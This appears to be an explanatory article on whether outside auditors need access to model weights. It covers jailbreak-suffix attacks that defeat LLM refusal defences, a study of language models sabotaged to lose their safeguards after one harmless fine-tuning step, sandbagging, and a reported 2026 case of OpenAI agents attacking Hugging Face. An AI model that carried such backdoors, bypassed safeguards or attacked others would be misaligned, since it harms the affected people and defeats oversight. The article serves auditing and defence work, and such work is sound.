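An auditor who can train the model further can check whether harmful abilities are really gone. Developers try to remove them by fine-tuning, but several studies found that training on a small number of harmful examples can bring them back. This matters most if the weights leak, the developer publishes them, or customers can fine-tune the model. Further training was also the blue team's most effective method in the British sandbagging game.

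Documents and training data can reveal things that are hard to find even with full access to the weights. If an auditor learns that an unrepresentative group rated the model's answers, she knows which biases to look for. She can see from internal test results what the developer has already covered, and having the developer's training code can save her weeks of searching for settings that work. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. In the loan case, a record of where the random numbers came from would be more useful than the weights, because no efficient inspector can detect the random-feature backdoor from the weights.

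### What a failed attack shows

An input that survives one attack may fall to a better one, while an input without a certificate may still be safe. For a fixed collection of inputs, therefore,

share certified ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share that survived the attack

A stronger attack can only lower the figure on the right, and a better certificate can only raise the one on the left.

The figure on the right has often been far too high. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers that supposedly withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the gradients useless to an attacker, for instance by adding a processing step that has no gradient. The researchers designed attacks that worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The original attacks had failed to find adversarial examples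 that already existed.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. In the attacks described earlier, an inside attacker searched on the complete system, including the defence. The team also tested an outside attacker, who searched for a suffix that worked on the undefended model and then tried it on the defended one. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Defence | Outside attacker | Inside attacker |
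|---|---|---|
| Filter that detects unnatural text | 70% to 100% | 0% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 94% to 100% | 0% |
| Reminder to behave responsibly | 86% to 100% | 0% |
| Protective text optimised by training | 86% to 100% | 0% to 2% |
| Random replacement of tokens | 92% to 100% | 82% to 86% |
| Random masking of tokens | 86% to 100% | 80% to 88% |

An auditor who had seen only the outside results might have approved any of these defences. (A program counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, so an answer that it didn't count as a refusal was not necessarily harmful.)

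Using gradients made this attack less successful, so they don't explain the inside attacker's advantage. In the 100-step version, the attacker tried up to 51,200 candidate suffixes per request and kept those that made a harmful answer more probable. An auditor could probably do this with grey-box access, if she could send enough queries to the whole system and see the probabilities of its next words. She would also need to know exactly how the system splits text into tokens. When the tokens used in the search didn't match those in the final test, the success rate fell from 88% to 9%. The experiment is therefore a strong argument for letting auditors test complete systems and read the code, but a weaker one for giving them the weights.

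The two random defences in the table still look strong to the inside attacker, although Chen and colleagues doubt that they are. The lower bound comes from randomized smoothing of a detector of harmful prompts, and its certificates cover changes much smaller than the twenty-token suffixes used in the attacks. The lower bound also applies to the detector's verdict, whereas the upper bound from the attack applies to the language model's refusals.

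Even this lower bound depends on a very cautious detector. It flags a prompt if its average score over noisy copies is at least 0.000046, so a yes/no detector needs to find only about one copy in 22,000 harmful. Chen and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.1 in six settings with replacements allowed anywhere in the prompt, and the average certified radius fell to zero in all six. A large radius can also be misleading. In the certificates against suffix attacks, the first ten tokens are fixed and free of noise. When the defence masked everything else, the certified radius became infinite because nothing the attacker might change reached the detector.

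Access to the network's internals might help most with this lower bound, because the average score on noisy copies can certify only a limited amount, as with images. This limit is most severe for long prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, they estimated that an attacker could replace an average of 14.6 tokens without removing the harmful meaning. The certificate covered only 6.6, and even a perfect detector could not have raised that above about eight with the same method. They suggest that better certificates for long texts may need information about the network itself.

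### One ordinary training step

All these bounds apply to a model with fixed weights, but developers update their models and customers fine-tune them. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) proves that black-box tests can't show how a model will behave after even one training step.

A network with two weights illustrates why. It multiplies its input by both of them:

f(x) = b × a × x

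In one version, a = 1 and b = 1. In the other, a = 100 and b = 0.01. Both versions return x for every input x, so no query can tell them apart. Now train each for one step on a single example, in which the correct answer for x = 1 is 0.9. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other one. With a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.01, the results are:

- In the first version, both weights become 0.999, so f(1) ≈ 0.998.
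- In the second version, a stays at about 100 and b falls from 0.01 to −0.09, so f(1) ≈ −9.

In a larger network, a and b are matrices. Someone who wants to plant a failure can choose them so that the next step produces a particular forbidden answer to a particular question. According to Bakman and colleagues, one step can produce up to h − 1 forbidden answers if the layer between the matrices has h units. Under mild conditions, their theorem holds for any list of forbidden answers and any training data, including harmless data.

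This limit on black-box access is stricter than the one for the model with a single bad 100-bit input. With enough time, a tester could find that input by querying all 2¹⁰⁰. Here she could query every input and still not know what the next training step will do, because the failure doesn't exist yet.

Bakman and colleagues then produced the effect in language models. They trained the models to behave well with their current weights and badly after one step on 32 harmless instructions. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

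| Test | Ordinary model, before and after the step | Prepared model, before | Prepared model, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers on AdvBench | 97.5%, 97.3% | 95.4% | 8.5% |
| Safe answers on HarmfulQA | 96.6%, 96.5% | 94.7% | 42.7% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8%, 58.2% | 54.9% | 6.2% |
| Score on private facts it should not reveal | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The failure often appeared with training data that the researchers hadn't used to prepare the model. The model gave safe answers to 22.3% of the AdvBench prompts after a step on a different set of general instructions, but still to 92.3% after a step on school mathematics problems. The preparation also failed at a step size ten times smaller.

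These models were sabotaged, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such extreme cases. They do cite earlier work in which overtraining a model on as few as ten harmless examples disabled its safeguards. Unlike the two versions of the small network, the sabotaged language models differ slightly from the originals before the step, so a thorough enough test might expose them. Bakman and colleagues reply that a saboteur can include any known test in the training.

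A test result or certificate therefore covers one set of weights. To cover later versions too, an adversarial guarantee would need a stated set U of permitted updates:

M after update u does not fail on x, for every x in S and every u in U

An auditor who can train a copy of the model can try some of these updates in advance and test the results. But she is then sampling from U and may miss the update that matters. If she had tried only the mathematics problems, she would have seen little wrong with the prepared Llama model. The developer can more simply repeat the tests after every update, since ordinary queries reveal the failure immediately once the update has been made. This doesn't protect people who download the weights and train the model themselves, unless they run the tests too.

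### Reasons to keep the weights in the building

The weights of a leading model are worth a lot of money, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that companies worry an outsider might steal, misuse or publish the weights. Training data and methods are also trade secrets. But most of the techniques an auditor would use require computing with the weights, and she can do that without taking a copy.

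One arrangement is a remote interface that runs the auditor's programs on the developer's servers and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The auditor could first develop her programs on a mock model she has full access to, then submit them to run on the real one. A safe interface is hard to design because some results reveal the weights. A layer's output is largely a weighted sum of its inputs, so someone who sees enough of both can work out the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which developers can object to particular requests and someone else decides.

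The auditor could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities on site, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors see confidential records under contracts and laws that punish leaks and restrict conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk to about the level that developers already accept from their own employees, some of whom leave to work for competitors.

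Neither arrangement fully protects against a dishonest developer. A remote interface could connect the auditor to a different model from the one customers use, so she needs a way to confirm that the two are the same. Black-box audits also have this problem.

Another objection is that inspection may not be worth the effort yet. In the auditing experiments with planted behaviours, the best tools often worked without access to the model's internals, and the tools that used the internals raised false alarms. Formal verifiers can handle only small networks or narrow properties. Casper and colleagues accept that interpretability methods are imperfect and that nobody knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly. These limits are a good reason not to treat a clean inspection as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to refuse access, since auditors can train a model further with little understanding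 of its weights, and they can't improve their tools without models to try them on.

Outside audits are expensive even without access to the weights. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the California state senator Jerry McNerney, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided this access for free, and the model METR used was from the same family as one involved in the attack. An auditor in this position depends on the company under investigation for both budget and tools.

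### Who may look inside in late 2026

The European Union has given itself the broadest powers to evaluate models. Article 92 of its AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, which include large language models. The office can do this if it lacks the information to judge whether a company is complying with the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts, demand access, and fine companies that refuse.

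*Article 92* mentions source code but not weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, explicitly includes them. The Commission may ask for the weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" if that suits the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Without those logs, the company would find it harder to learn the tests and train the model to pass them. The experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols.

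These are powers to investigate particular models. They don't mean somebody will inspect every model's weights before release, and they give no rights to a bank or an independent researcher.

Illinois will require regular audits, but with a narrower purpose. Its Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. McDermott (2026), a law firm, explains in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* by Latham & Watkins (2026), another law firm, the auditor receives all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published. She can check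 most of a company's compliance from documents and test records, though she might argue that she needs the weights for some question. The law removes one possible obstacle to sharing them, since under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it.

California's two new laws, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, deal mainly with who may act as an auditor. According to CIO Dive, Senate Bill 813 establishes how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organisations under Senate Bill 813. As described, neither law gives auditors a right to see the weights, so auditors may have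 to negotiate for anything beyond tests and documents.

Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators could have the same access to weights and activations as employees, or they could see little more than test results and internal documents. The pledges are voluntary, so the evaluators' access depends on what each company agrees to, and the company can later withdraw it.
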